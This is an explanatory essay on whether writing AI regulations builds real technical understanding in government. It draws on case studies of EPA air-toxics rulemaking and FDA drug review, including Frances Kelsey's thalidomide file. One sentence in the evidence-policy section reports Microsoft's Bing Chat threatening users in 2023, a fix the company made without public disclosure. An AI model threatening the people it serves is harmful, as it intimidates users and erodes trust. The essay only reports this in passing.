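# Does drafting AI rules give governments real technical understanding?

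## The claim and how to test it

Rule drafting turns a law's general aims into requirements that a company can meet or break. Legislators tell an agency to keep the air clean or medicines safe. Officials then decide how much of a pollutant a factory may release and how to measure it, or what a drug company must show before it may sell a pill. Some of the texts they write bind companies, while others are official codes that show one way of complying with a law. Officials normally consult the companies concerned, and anyone else who chooses to take part, before finishing either kind.

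Regulators deal with technologies that they did not build and often do not know well. A company nearly always knows more about its product than its regulator does, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. The gap is unusually wide in artificial intelligence. Regulators can crash a car or take a medical device apart, and published physics or biology helps them predict how the next one will perform. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that little of this carries over to the largest AI models. Their makers keep the training methods secret, academic researchers cannot afford to reproduce the models, and no settled science predicts what they will do. Governments therefore depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

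Some scholars and officials hold that drafting AI rules by itself narrows the gap in governments' technical understanding. Matt Sheehan made this claim most clearly in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), where he wrote that China's regulators were "steadily building up their bureaucratic know-how and regulatory capacity" by issuing one targeted AI rule after another.

That sentence covers both state capacity and technical understanding. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it includes budgets, legal powers, forms and databases as well as people. Technical understanding is narrower. It is knowledge that lets government staff judge a technology, or a company's claims about it, without relying on the company. A ministry can gain a good deal of capacity, such as a working filing system, while its staff still cannot tell a sound filing from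 a misleading one. Few people would deny that writing rules builds some capacity. The claim that it also builds understanding is more interesting and much harder to establish.

### How drafting could teach officials

Drafting most plausibly builds understanding by forcing officials to ask precise questions. A minister can call for safe AI in a speech without giving details, but the official who writes the rule has to say which systems it covers, who tests them, on what, and which result counts as a failure. An official who can't answer one of these questions has to find someone who can, and may learn that nobody can.

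Officials can also write a requirement without knowing how anyone could meet it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI laws and policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research at the time, and found that many requirements depended on tools that did not yet exist. The EU's AI Act, for instance, obliges the makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) to evaluate them under standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. In 2024, no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. Such clauses can be defended, since legislators may set a target to get researchers to build the tools. But then the text shows what the drafters wanted, not whether they knew how it could be done.

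Drafting also brings in evidence. A company that ignores a ministry's questionnaire has a strong reason to respond to a draft rule that would change its costs, and a rule in force can require the company to hand over documents every year.

Drafting AI rules can also help agencies hire technical staff, because a finance ministry will find it harder to refuse posts tied to a legal duty with a deadline than a vague request for more expertise. The direction of cause is open to dispute, though. John Nay and Troy Paredes, both of the company Norm Ai, put the hiring first in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*. They argue that agencies should bring in engineers and computer scientists, whose knowledge will then improve the rules.

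Finally, drafting produces tools that governments can reuse, such as a registry, a database in which companies must file information about their products. Reusing a registry takes much less effort than designing one. Sheehan calls China's version "regulatory scaffolding" for later rules, but says the information in the filings may or may not prove useful. A registry adds to a government's capacity, but it contributes to understanding only when somebody reads the filings and can tell what is missing from them.

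### Learning from the companies

Critics grant that officials learn something while they draft. Their objection is to the teacher.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In older accounts, companies bring this about with inducements such as campaign money or the prospect of a well-paid job. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, also describes a cultural kind, in which officials come to identify with company staff and defer to them.

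Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) defines information capture as gaining control over a rule through an excess of information, which requires neither money nor friendship. Anyone may comment on a proposed American federal rule, at any length, and the agency must consider everything it receives. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs and trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence, but agencies have no such filter. Wagner calls this "filter failure", a phrase she took from the internet writer Clay Shirky.

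Companies have specialised knowledge and the money to send an agency a great deal of it, while the work of reading it falls on others. The agency may be sued over a technical point it neglects. As the material piles up, public-interest groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out. Officials then lose critics who would have told them which of the companies' claims were wrong or irrelevant, and they work from a record that one side wrote. Wagner stresses that this can happen to officials who are determined to resist it, even if no company intends it.

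Much of the contact between agencies and industry happens even earlier, before a proposal is published. At that stage an American agency may talk to whomever it likes and need not put the conversations on record. Wagner quotes an official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, who told the scholar Cary Coglianese why the agency brought industry in so early. The alternative was to consult textbooks and write ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." The quote equally supports the view that governments learn by drafting, since the agency's staff plainly expected to learn something from those meetings. What matters is whether the staff could contradict the companies afterwards. If they learned only from those companies, they would be badly placed to notice what had been left out.

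Wagner's account depends heavily on lawsuits, and her evidence comes mainly from American environmental rules, where industry supplied most of the comments. In countries where companies seldom take regulators to court, the flood of information should be weaker. But companies everywhere can use a quieter method, sending regulators only a little carefully chosen information. Von Knebel counts that as information capture too, and warns that regulators who fall behind the technology lose the ability to ask critical questions. This wider definition is more useful. It covers any regulator that becomes dependent on industry because industry supplies the information it works from, whether or not that information comes as a flood.

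### What an agency needs in order to learn

Two ideas from outside the study of regulation help to predict when officials will learn from drafting and when they will merely receive information.

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a company's ability to see the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, based partly on evidence from psychology. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, companies that do their own research make better use of other people's.

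If agencies learn the way companies do, brief exposure achieves little, so a handful of workshops with engineers should have little lasting effect. Hiring one excellent expert to translate for everybody else (a "gatekeeper" in Cohen and Levinthal's terms) is not enough either, because colleagues need some background to follow the translation. When a technology changes fast and unpredictably, it is also unclear who in the organisation could use a new piece of information, and a single gatekeeper may pass it to nobody. Because learning one thing makes the next easier to learn, an agency that neglects a subject early may never catch up.

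This supports both sides of the dispute. Because starting late is dangerous, governments have reason to begin drafting early, even badly. But because learning requires prior knowledge, there is reason to expect little from a ministry that begins with no technical staff, however many experts it consults. Cohen and Levinthal were also writing about firms, which can learn from sales figures that they have misunderstood something, while an agency may not find out for years.

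The other idea comes from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. They distinguish the expertise of people who can contribute to a field, for example by running its experiments, from interactional expertise, which a reviewer of their book in American Scientist described as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". Collins himself is the model case. Through long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

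Months of consultation are good training in discussing a technical subject, which may be all an official needs to write a workable definition or notice that two companies have contradicted each other. But checking a company's test result probably requires someone to run the test again. Collins also had an advantage over most officials, because the physicists had no product for him to approve.

### Which should come first

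If governments learn by drafting, they have a reason to draft before they fully understand. Many people in AI policy think understanding should come first. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, saying the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Writing rules in ignorance does have drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or disclosure duties can burden research and protect the largest companies from competition.

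Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence will not emerge on its own. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may come out in court. A government that waits for proof therefore depends on companies that have good reasons not to produce it.

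Their argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce evidence. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

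Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that all this burdens developers by saying that paperwork is a far smaller burden than a ban, and that the large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items. They respond to the worry that disclosure today leads to bans tomorrow by saying that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Both replies seem fair, but a duty to file documents only moves information from a company to a government, and somebody in the government still has to be able to understand it. Casper and colleagues evidently expect governments to need such people, since they put a public institute that researches risks and evaluates AI systems at the top of their list.

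In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for "frontier" models, meaning models at or beyond the limit of what governments have seen. Hadfield argues that states have always had to make things legible before they could govern them, an idea she takes from James Scott's work on how states used land maps and official surnames to collect taxes. A developer would tell the government how much computing power and data went into a model, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any standard. The government would keep the disclosures confidential and punish fraudulent or incomplete ones. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check a work permit, so suspending a registration could quickly halt the use of a dangerous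 model.

Hadfield also wants the government to staff the registry so that the work of reading filings builds expertise, and she hopes it will be the "seed crystal" of whatever regulators the evidence later justifies. This is the most deliberate version of the learning claim because it makes understanding a purpose of the rule, whereas Sheehan saw it as a by-product. Officials who see every developer's disclosures can compare them and may notice that one reports a danger another leaves out, so they would learn more than they would from any single company's tutorial. But the filings still come from companies, so they won't include the results of tests that no developer has run.

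The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In the month of his veto, Newsom also asked three academics, including Cuéllar, for a report on how California should govern AI, and Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Their principle is "trust but verify", and they recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning measures such as transparency requirements, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, even the 2024 article had called for a registry and incident reports, though it gave regulators no particular role in either. The two camps still disagree about how much to make compulsory and how soon. Britain is a useful comparison because it held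 off legislating and set up a testing body, so its officials could learn without drafting binding rules.

### Five questions

Counting staff or consultation replies doesn't measure what officials understand, though these are the usual figures because they are easy to collect. A headcount includes lawyers and people who log correspondence, and it records what a government paid for, which may differ from the expertise it gained. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that an organisation's ability to learn is more than the sum of its members' abilities. For example, ten engineers add very little if their findings never reach the people drafting the rules.

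The number of consultation replies is a worse measure, since on Wagner's account more replies can accompany less understanding. She cites one EPA rule that drew 481 commenters. Staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing the comments, and one contractor spent another 800 hours.

Five questions get closer to the thing itself:

1. Who holds the knowledge: government staff, or the contractors, advisers and companies they deal with?
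2. Where did it come from?
3. Has it caught something that a company missed or left out?
4. Did it last?
5. Did drafting cause it, or did hiring, testing or enforcement?

Suppose an official, Marta, spends a year drafting a rule on chatbots that give advice about medicines. By the end she can explain how developers test such a chatbot and why the results vary. She learned this from pharmacists, a university laboratory and three competing companies, so no single firm taught her. Then a company states in a safety report that its chatbot answered 98 per cent of 2,000 dosage questions correctly. Marta understands every line and accepts the report. Six months later a hospital pharmacist notices that none of the questions concerned children. Marta had the vocabulary to ask for a breakdown by age, but she didn't think to, perhaps because she had never built a test herself.

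Marta does well on who holds the knowledge and where it came from, but she fails on whether it has helped find an error. That failure matters most, because technical understanding means being able to judge a company's claims without relying on the company, and an official who finds an error has done that. The test is harsh, though. A careful company may leave nothing to find, and agencies often keep their findings confidential, so if an agency has no known findings, that is weak evidence of ignorance. Finding an error is also not proof of understanding. If a whistleblower tells an agency where to look, the agency deserves credit for listening, but its engineers may have understood nothing.

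Suppose Marta leaves for one of the companies the following spring. Unless colleagues worked beside her, or she left tests and notes they can use, the ministry is roughly where it started. Or suppose she had trained as a pharmacist before she joined. Then the ministry gained much of her understanding when it hired her, and the year of drafting added only the part about chatbots.

Whether drafting rules improved an agency's understanding is the hardest question to answer, because agencies tend to draft, hire, test and enforce within the same few years. The most useful evidence is about timing, above all what staff could already do before the first draft, and about agencies that did only one of these four things.

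## US air pollution rules: who gave the agency its information

US rules on toxic air pollution are a rare case where there is a count of who spoke to a regulator while it was still deciding what to write. In 1990 Congress told EPA to limit the toxic chemicals that large industrial plants release into the air. The agency had about ten years to write separate rules for more than a hundred industries, such as boat building and coke ovens. Those emissions had been almost unrestricted until then, so its staff had a lot to learn about many factories.

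### How an American agency makes a rule

Work on a rule usually starts years before the public sees anything. Officials read the technical literature, commission studies and talk to companies. They then publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite written comments, usually for sixty to ninety days for air rules. After considering the comments, they publish a final rule and explain why they rejected the significant objections. The White House budget office reviews rules that cost the economy more than $100 million a year. Opponents can challenge a final rule in a federal appeals court, which can send it back if the agency's reasons are inadequate.

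The risk of a lawsuit leads agencies to do most of the work on a rule before they propose it. Judges have held that the public must have a chance to comment on anything important in a rule, so an agency that changes its proposal substantially may have to publish a new one and take comments again. Officials try to avoid this by making the proposal nearly final, so they need technical information early. On the air toxics rules, EPA spent nearly four years on average preparing a proposal and about a year and a half turning it into a final rule.

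### Counting the contacts

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined ninety of these rules, nearly the whole set, for signs of the information capture that Wagner had described a year earlier. EPA had a reputation for resisting the older kinds of capture, so any tilt towards industry was more likely to come from the procedure than from officials with something to gain. Law students used the index of each rule's docket, the file on which a court would judge the rule, to record who had contacted the agency, when and how.

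Before EPA proposed a rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency about it, counting letters, calls and meetings. State regulators had nine, and public-interest groups had 0.7. Wagner and colleagues report that industry had "at least 170 times" as many contacts as public-interest groups, but their averages give a ratio of 120 to one. EPA's formal requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges per rule, and including them raises the ratio to about 240 to one. EPA didn't have to log contacts at this stage, so the true totals are probably higher, though former employees suggested to the researchers that the logs were not biased towards one side.

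The comment period was a little less one-sided. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and commented on every rule, while public-interest groups sent 4 per cent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Courts ordered EPA to issue 73 per cent of the rules after lawsuits over missed deadlines, and environmental groups almost certainly brought most of those suits. These groups pressed EPA to write the rules on time but took little part in shaping their content. This may have backfired, since an agency in a hurry relies more on whoever already has the information.

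EPA's published explanations listed about 22 significant issues raised in comments per rule, and the agency changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement. EPA tended to make more weakening changes when industry sent more comments (a correlation of 0.56). It turned down about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

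These last figures are less reliable than the contact counts. The coders could not tell large changes from small ones. They assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and they often disagreed about how to classify a change, especially the few that favored the public-interest groups. A change that weakens a rule can also reflect better information. For example, if a proposal requires equipment that won't fit in an older plant, the plant's owner is most likely to notice.

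### Does business win elsewhere?

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on about forty low-profile rules from four federal agencies between 1994 and 2001. Business sent 57 per cent of the comments and public-interest groups 6 per cent. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that influence grew with business's share of the comments. However, in an earlier study of eight rules, which Wagner and colleagues summarise, Marissa Golden found that agencies resisted major changes and, when they did make changes, tended to side with commenters who already supported the proposal.

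The tilt toward business also appears when the White House budget office reviews rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that the office had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public-interest groups had.

Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* that attention from Congress limits what interest groups can achieve. Members of Congress wrote to EPA about only sixteen of the ninety air toxics rules, and major newspapers covered only twelve. AI rules attract far more attention than rules on coke ovens, so the imbalance could well be smaller for them.

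Agencies also differ. In *Deliberative Rulemaking* (2021), Wagner, West and colleagues followed 125 rules at three agencies from the early 1980s to 2009. They found that officials took outside groups seriously and that much of the influential contact came before or after the formal comment period. But they judged the process troubled at EPA and at the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, in roughly opposite ways, and found more to recommend at the communications regulator, the FCC. EPA's ratios are therefore a poor guide to agencies where well-organised groups oppose each other.

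### What officials understood

These counts show only who talked. A docket entry for a phone call looks the same whether an EPA engineer questioned a company's figures or copied them down. Comment totals have another weakness. Most public comments on federal rules come from organised campaigns and resemble signatures on a petition, according to *Public Pressure*, a study of why agencies sometimes receive so many comments.

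The dockets show that EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry, so its staff were asking questions as well as receiving submissions. EPA also turned down some industry requests, which suggests that someone weighed the arguments, although it may have refused for legal or political reasons. The researchers did not count how often staff found a mistake in a company's data, which would have been the most useful number.

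The person weighing the arguments may also have been a contractor rather than an official. EPA commissioned more than twenty studies per rule from outside contractors. Contractors also took companies' calls, attended meetings and wrote at least the first draft of the agency's replies to comments. On some rules they seem to have talked to interest groups far more than EPA staff did. EPA gained what a contractor learned about coke ovens this way only if an official learned it too.

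### Making companies produce data

Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA order a plant's owner to keep records, install monitors, test emissions and hand over the results, so the agency doesn't have to rely on what companies volunteer. EPA staff may also enter the plant and take samples. Companies still run most of the tests, but EPA decides what information to collect and can require it from every plant in an industry. Even the owner of an unusually clean plant, who might prefer to keep its performance from competitors and regulators, must by law report the results if EPA asks.

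This is the strongest answer to information capture in the air rules. Drafting gave EPA a reason to use it, because Congress had specified what the agency must find out. In an industry with thirty or more plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent. In a smaller industry, EPA uses the average of the best five. It may set a stricter limit after weighing the cost.

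Suppose an industry has fifty plants, and each measures how many grams of a toxic solvent it releases per tonne of product. Twelve per cent of fifty is six. The six cleanest plants report 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams, which add up to 24, so the average is 4. Every existing plant must then get down to 4 grams, including one that now releases 40. (Real calculations also allow for the way a plant's emissions vary from day to day.)

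Suppose the plant at 2 grams and one of the plants at 3 never send in their data. The Act counts only plants for which EPA has emissions information, and 12 per cent of 48 still rounds to six. If the next cleanest plants release 8 and 9 grams, the best six are 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and their average is 6. The limit is now 50 per cent higher, though nobody has told EPA anything false. EPA can use section 114 to get the missing data, but only if its staff know the two plants exist and think to ask.

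The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on difficult judgements. Engineers have to decide which plants are similar enough to compare, and whether a low reading reflects good equipment, an unusual raw material or a good day. Companies have an interest in each answer. EPA could check some of their claims against the permits that state regulators sent in, which showed what limits plants were already meeting. Chemists also agree on how to measure grams of solvent, whereas AI regulators often have no agreed way to measure what they regulate.

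Having data did not always lead EPA to write a sound rule. Six of the air toxics rules reached a court judgment, and environmental groups won five of those cases. EPA had repeatedly declined to set any limit on a pollutant when most plants had not yet found a way to control it. EPA had misread the statute, and better engineering would not have prevented that mistake.

EPA's forecasts were also imperfect. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the most expensive early rules. Printers and pulp and paper mills made important cuts in their toxic emissions before the rules took effect, but the mills cut less than EPA had expected. Such checks are scarce, which *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* attributes partly to a lack of detailed enough data. For most of these rules, EPA has therefore had no systematic way of learning whether its forecasts were right.

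### Learning after the first draft

Agencies learn of some of their mistakes because people who have to live with a rule complain about it. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 rules at EPA, OSHA and the FCC after their publication. The agencies revised 73 per cent of them at least once and issued 462 revisions, about 2.5 for every original rule. EPA revised 67 of its 81 air toxics rules in the sample. Hardly any of the revisions came from the formal reviews of old rules that presidents have ordered since the 1970s.

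Some of the revisions reflect learning. Inspectors find that a requirement causes trouble in factories, or lawyers find that they can't enforce a clause, and the agency rewrites it. OSHA revised its rules on concrete construction after a series of workplace disasters. EPA made eight changes at once to a rule for aluminium recycling plants, to deal with problems and ambiguities that had come up since it was issued. In such cases officials learned more from experience and enforcement than from drafting, though they had to put a draft into force first.

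The total still overstates how much the agencies learned. Corrections were the second most common kind of revision, and many were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table. Agreements with the manufacturers who had to run the tests produced nearly three-quarters of the changes to EPA's chemical-testing rules, and EPA often published the new wording without explaining the change. Some of those agreements may have fixed a test that didn't work, and others may only have made it cheaper, but an outsider reading the Federal Register could not tell which.

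Outsiders also had fewer chances to object to revisions than to the original rule. Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. EPA used one of the others to exempt a class of solvent-cleaning machines from a federal permit requirement. Industry's advantage in supplying information could therefore continue long after the original rule was final.

Revising rules may at least help an agency keep its knowledge. Wagner and colleagues found that the air toxics rules EPA revised at all were revised roughly every other year. Each time, someone had to work out why the rule was written as it was, though a contractor could do that instead of agency staff.

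## The FDA: how drug rules and drug reviews built expertise

Under the air toxics rules, a plant that sent EPA no data could loosen the limit for its whole industry. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has seen enough evidence, so missing data works against the company. FDA has worked in roughly this way since 1938, which is long enough to compare what its officials learned by writing rules with what they learned by reviewing individual drugs.

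### Kelsey and thalidomide

In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. Its laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, but did not test it for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA had no authority over drug safety at the time, and could seize the bottles only because Massengill had called the product an elixir, a name legally reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

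Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to send FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. About a month later she received an application from the Merrell company of Cincinnati to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Merrell expected quick approval.

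Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes what the file's three reviewers found. The chemist found mistakes in the translations of the German documents. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorb thalidomide poorly, so the animal studies were a poor guide to its effects on people. Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports read like advertising, and she recognised some of the names from dubious papers submitted to a medical journal where she had once worked. The long-term toxicity studies were also too short. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, called one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon".

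Kelsey had no proof that the pill was dangerous, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that she needed such proof to refuse it outright. But she could tell Merrell that its application was incomplete, and she did so repeatedly. Each time, the company had to resubmit it with more data, and the 60 days started again.

In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell had not mentioned this. In May she wrote to the company that the evidence "apparently was known to Merrell without being forthrightly disclosed in the application". WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recalling that Merrell's representative thought her letter slightly libellous. She also asked for evidence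 that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell had none. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey had caught a company leaving something out, which is the hardest of the five tests. She also had some luck, because she did not know about the birth defects, and her objections mattered because they held the drug back until doctors abroad had noticed the defects. The news of the nerve damage came from a letter in a journal that anyone could buy, but she needed some knowledge of pharmacology to see what it meant for a pill that its maker presented as almost harmless.

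Kelsey already had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology when she joined the FDA. As a student in Chicago, she had worked on the animal tests that traced the 1937 deaths to the solvent. The agency gained this knowledge by hiring her. Drafting contributed only indirectly, through a law Congress had written 22 years earlier that brought Merrell's file to her for review.

That law also had a large gap, because a company could give an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational" use without telling FDA much about it. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that draws on drug history, puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17.

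### Writing down what counts as proof

FDA proposed new rules on human trials in August 1962, two months before Congress passed the 1962 Drug Amendments, the law now best known for those rules. In addition to showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to show that it worked, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The law also required FDA to actively approve a drug before it could go on sale, rather than letting approval take effect if the agency did not act.

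The rules on trials took effect in 1963. Before testing a new drug on people, a company had to send FDA its animal results, its trial plan and the names of the doctors who would run the trials. The rules also described three phases that companies still follow. In phase 1, a few people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so researchers can see how the body handles it and which doses are safe. Phase 2 tests it on a small number of patients with the disease. Phase 3 tests it on many more, to measure the benefit and find less common side effects. Kelsey went on to head the branch that handled these filings. According to FDA's account of her career, she later led the division that checked the doctors who ran the trials, and stayed there until the 1990s.

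The 1962 law also covered drugs that FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. FDA had too few staff to re-examine them all, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body of leading scientists. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts reviewed the evidence that the companies supplied. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the panels covered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses and found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

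The panels' expertise was outside FDA, just as the contractors' knowledge of coke ovens was outside EPA. But FDA had to act on the panels' verdicts, and that forced its staff to work out their own position. When the agency tried to withdraw drugs, companies went to court and offered doctors' opinions and years of good sales as proof that the products worked. FDA needed a definition of an "adequate and well-controlled" study that would hold up in court. It issued one in 1969 without asking for public comment, and a federal court in Delaware blocked it for that reason. FDA then took comments and issued the rule again in May 1970.

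Under the 1970 rule, a study had to compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, an established drug or, in some cases, the known course of the disease in earlier patients. Researchers had to explain how they had chosen the patients and assigned them to groups, what they had done to reduce bias, and how they had analysed the results. Doctors' testimonials alone were no longer enough to get a drug approved.

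FDA's staff had to decide whether a comparison with past patients could ever be good enough, which is the kind of precise question that drafting is supposed to force on officials. They decided it could be, for diseases whose course is predictable. However, they wrote the rule after three decades of reading applications and a year after the panels had finished, so they had already seen many bad studies.

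### Reading the data instead of the summary

A company applying for drug approval sends the FDA a summary of its trials and the underlying records for each patient. FDA statisticians use these records to recalculate the main result. They also compare the analysis with the plan the company filed before the trial, to see whether it measured what it had promised to measure. Medical reviewers read the individual files of patients who died, fell seriously ill or dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and check the submitted data against the original records.

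In a hypothetical trial of 400 patients, half take the drug and half take a placebo. The company reports in its summary that, among patients who completed the treatment, 60 per cent improved on the drug and 47 per cent on the placebo. The patient records show that 50 people on the drug dropped out, most of them because it made them sick, compared with 20 on the placebo. So 90 of the 150 who finished on the drug improved, and 85 of the 180 who finished on the placebo. If the reviewer counts everyone who started and treats the dropouts as failures, the drug helped 45 per cent and the placebo 42.5 per cent. The drug's advantage falls from about 13 percentage points to 2.5, although every number in the summary was correct.

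Treating all dropouts as failures is debatable, so a careful statistician will also try several other approaches, which someone with only the summary can't do.

In a 2008 study of twelve antidepressants, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues measured how much difference this access makes. FDA had received 74 trials of these drugs and judged 38 of them positive. Medical journals published all but one of the 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while FDA's reviewers had put the figure at 51 per cent. The reviewers could see the difference because the 1963 rules required companies to file their trials with FDA in advance.

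FDA staff have sometimes looked at evidence beyond a single drug application. In the 1970s, when the evidence on amphetamines as slimming pills was disputed, the agency analysed 200 trials with 10,000 patients. According to FDA's history of drug regulation, it concluded that the drugs did help people lose weight but that their labels should recommend them only for short-term use.

Europe's medicines regulators also wrote detailed rules on clinical trials, but this did not by itself lead them to recalculate companies' results. They mostly relied on companies' own analyses, and the European Medicines Agency did not begin a pilot scheme for analysing patient-level data until 2022.

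### Carpenter's argument

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made the case for FDA's influence in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of how the agency came to regulate drugs. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he divided its power into three kinds. Directive power lets FDA order a company to do something, such as submit to an inspection. Gatekeeping power is its veto over new drugs. This works even when FDA doesn't use it, because companies drop promising compounds in phase 2 if they expect a refusal. Conceptual power lets FDA shape the vocabulary and methods that everyone in the field uses.

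Carpenter's main examples of conceptual power are the three phases of trials and the bioequivalence test. To pass that test, a generic drug must deliver the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood as the original, at about the same rate. Companies, universities and foreign regulators now plan research in these terms. A former employee of the FDA's drug centre, who reviewed the book for Asterisk after the job losses of 2025, found this part of the argument the most convincing.

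If Carpenter is right, FDA learned from industry but also taught companies what a good trial looks like. Common standards also make omissions easier to catch. When every application follows the same plan, a reviewer who has read fifty of them will notice that the fifty-first lacks a long-term toxicity study. No agency has yet set such standards for AI. Companies largely choose their own tests and decide how to report them, so an official is much less likely to spot a gap.

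The book's critics accept much of the history but object to the outcome. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes how large controlled studies displaced doctors' testimonials and how the American Medical Association, once the main source of information on drug safety, gave up its seal of approval. The review presents this as a government agency expanding its control, and criticizes FDA for distrusting the medical profession. FDA may well have done so, but the thalidomide file shows why a reviewer would distrust testimonials. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology by a longtime FDA watcher, is more relevant here. It notes that FDA has at some time delegated nearly every part of its reviews to outside advisers and consultants, keeping only the final decision. So some of the expertise credited to FDA belongs to people in universities and hospitals. But outside advisers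 usually have less commercial interest in the outcome than a company does, and FDA's own staff have to know enough to choose and question them.

### What drafting added

The timing suggests that FDA learned more from reviewing drugs than from drafting rules. In 1960 a chemist, a pharmacologist and a newly hired doctor found the gaps in Merrell's file under the old law, before anybody had written the trial rules. Carpenter also argues that long before 1962, FDA's medical officers were considering whether drugs worked, because they couldn't call a risky drug safe without asking what good it did. On that view, the 1962 law and the rules that followed mainly formalized standards reviewers had already developed.

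A reviewer also gets feedback that a rule writer rarely gets. Each application brings a new case with new data, and the company will argue with every objection. After approval, doctors report side effects, so FDA learns of at least some of its mistakes. EPA had no comparable check on most of its forecasts. Because FDA can reject an application, companies have a reason to answer its questions properly.

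But the rules gave the reviewers better material to learn from. Without the 1963 rules, they would still have seen trials only after companies had chosen which ones to send. The 1970 rule also held companies to the same definition of a good study even when their medical officer was less stubborn than Kelsey, and new recruits could learn that definition from the written rule. So drafting helped the FDA keep and spread an understanding that its staff had mostly gained elsewhere.

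### Who pays, who leaves

FDA's critics have long worried about the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the review of their products. In the 2025 financial year these fees covered 77 per cent of the $1.76 billion that FDA spent on reviewing drugs, down from 78 per cent the year before but up from 74 per cent in 2021, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

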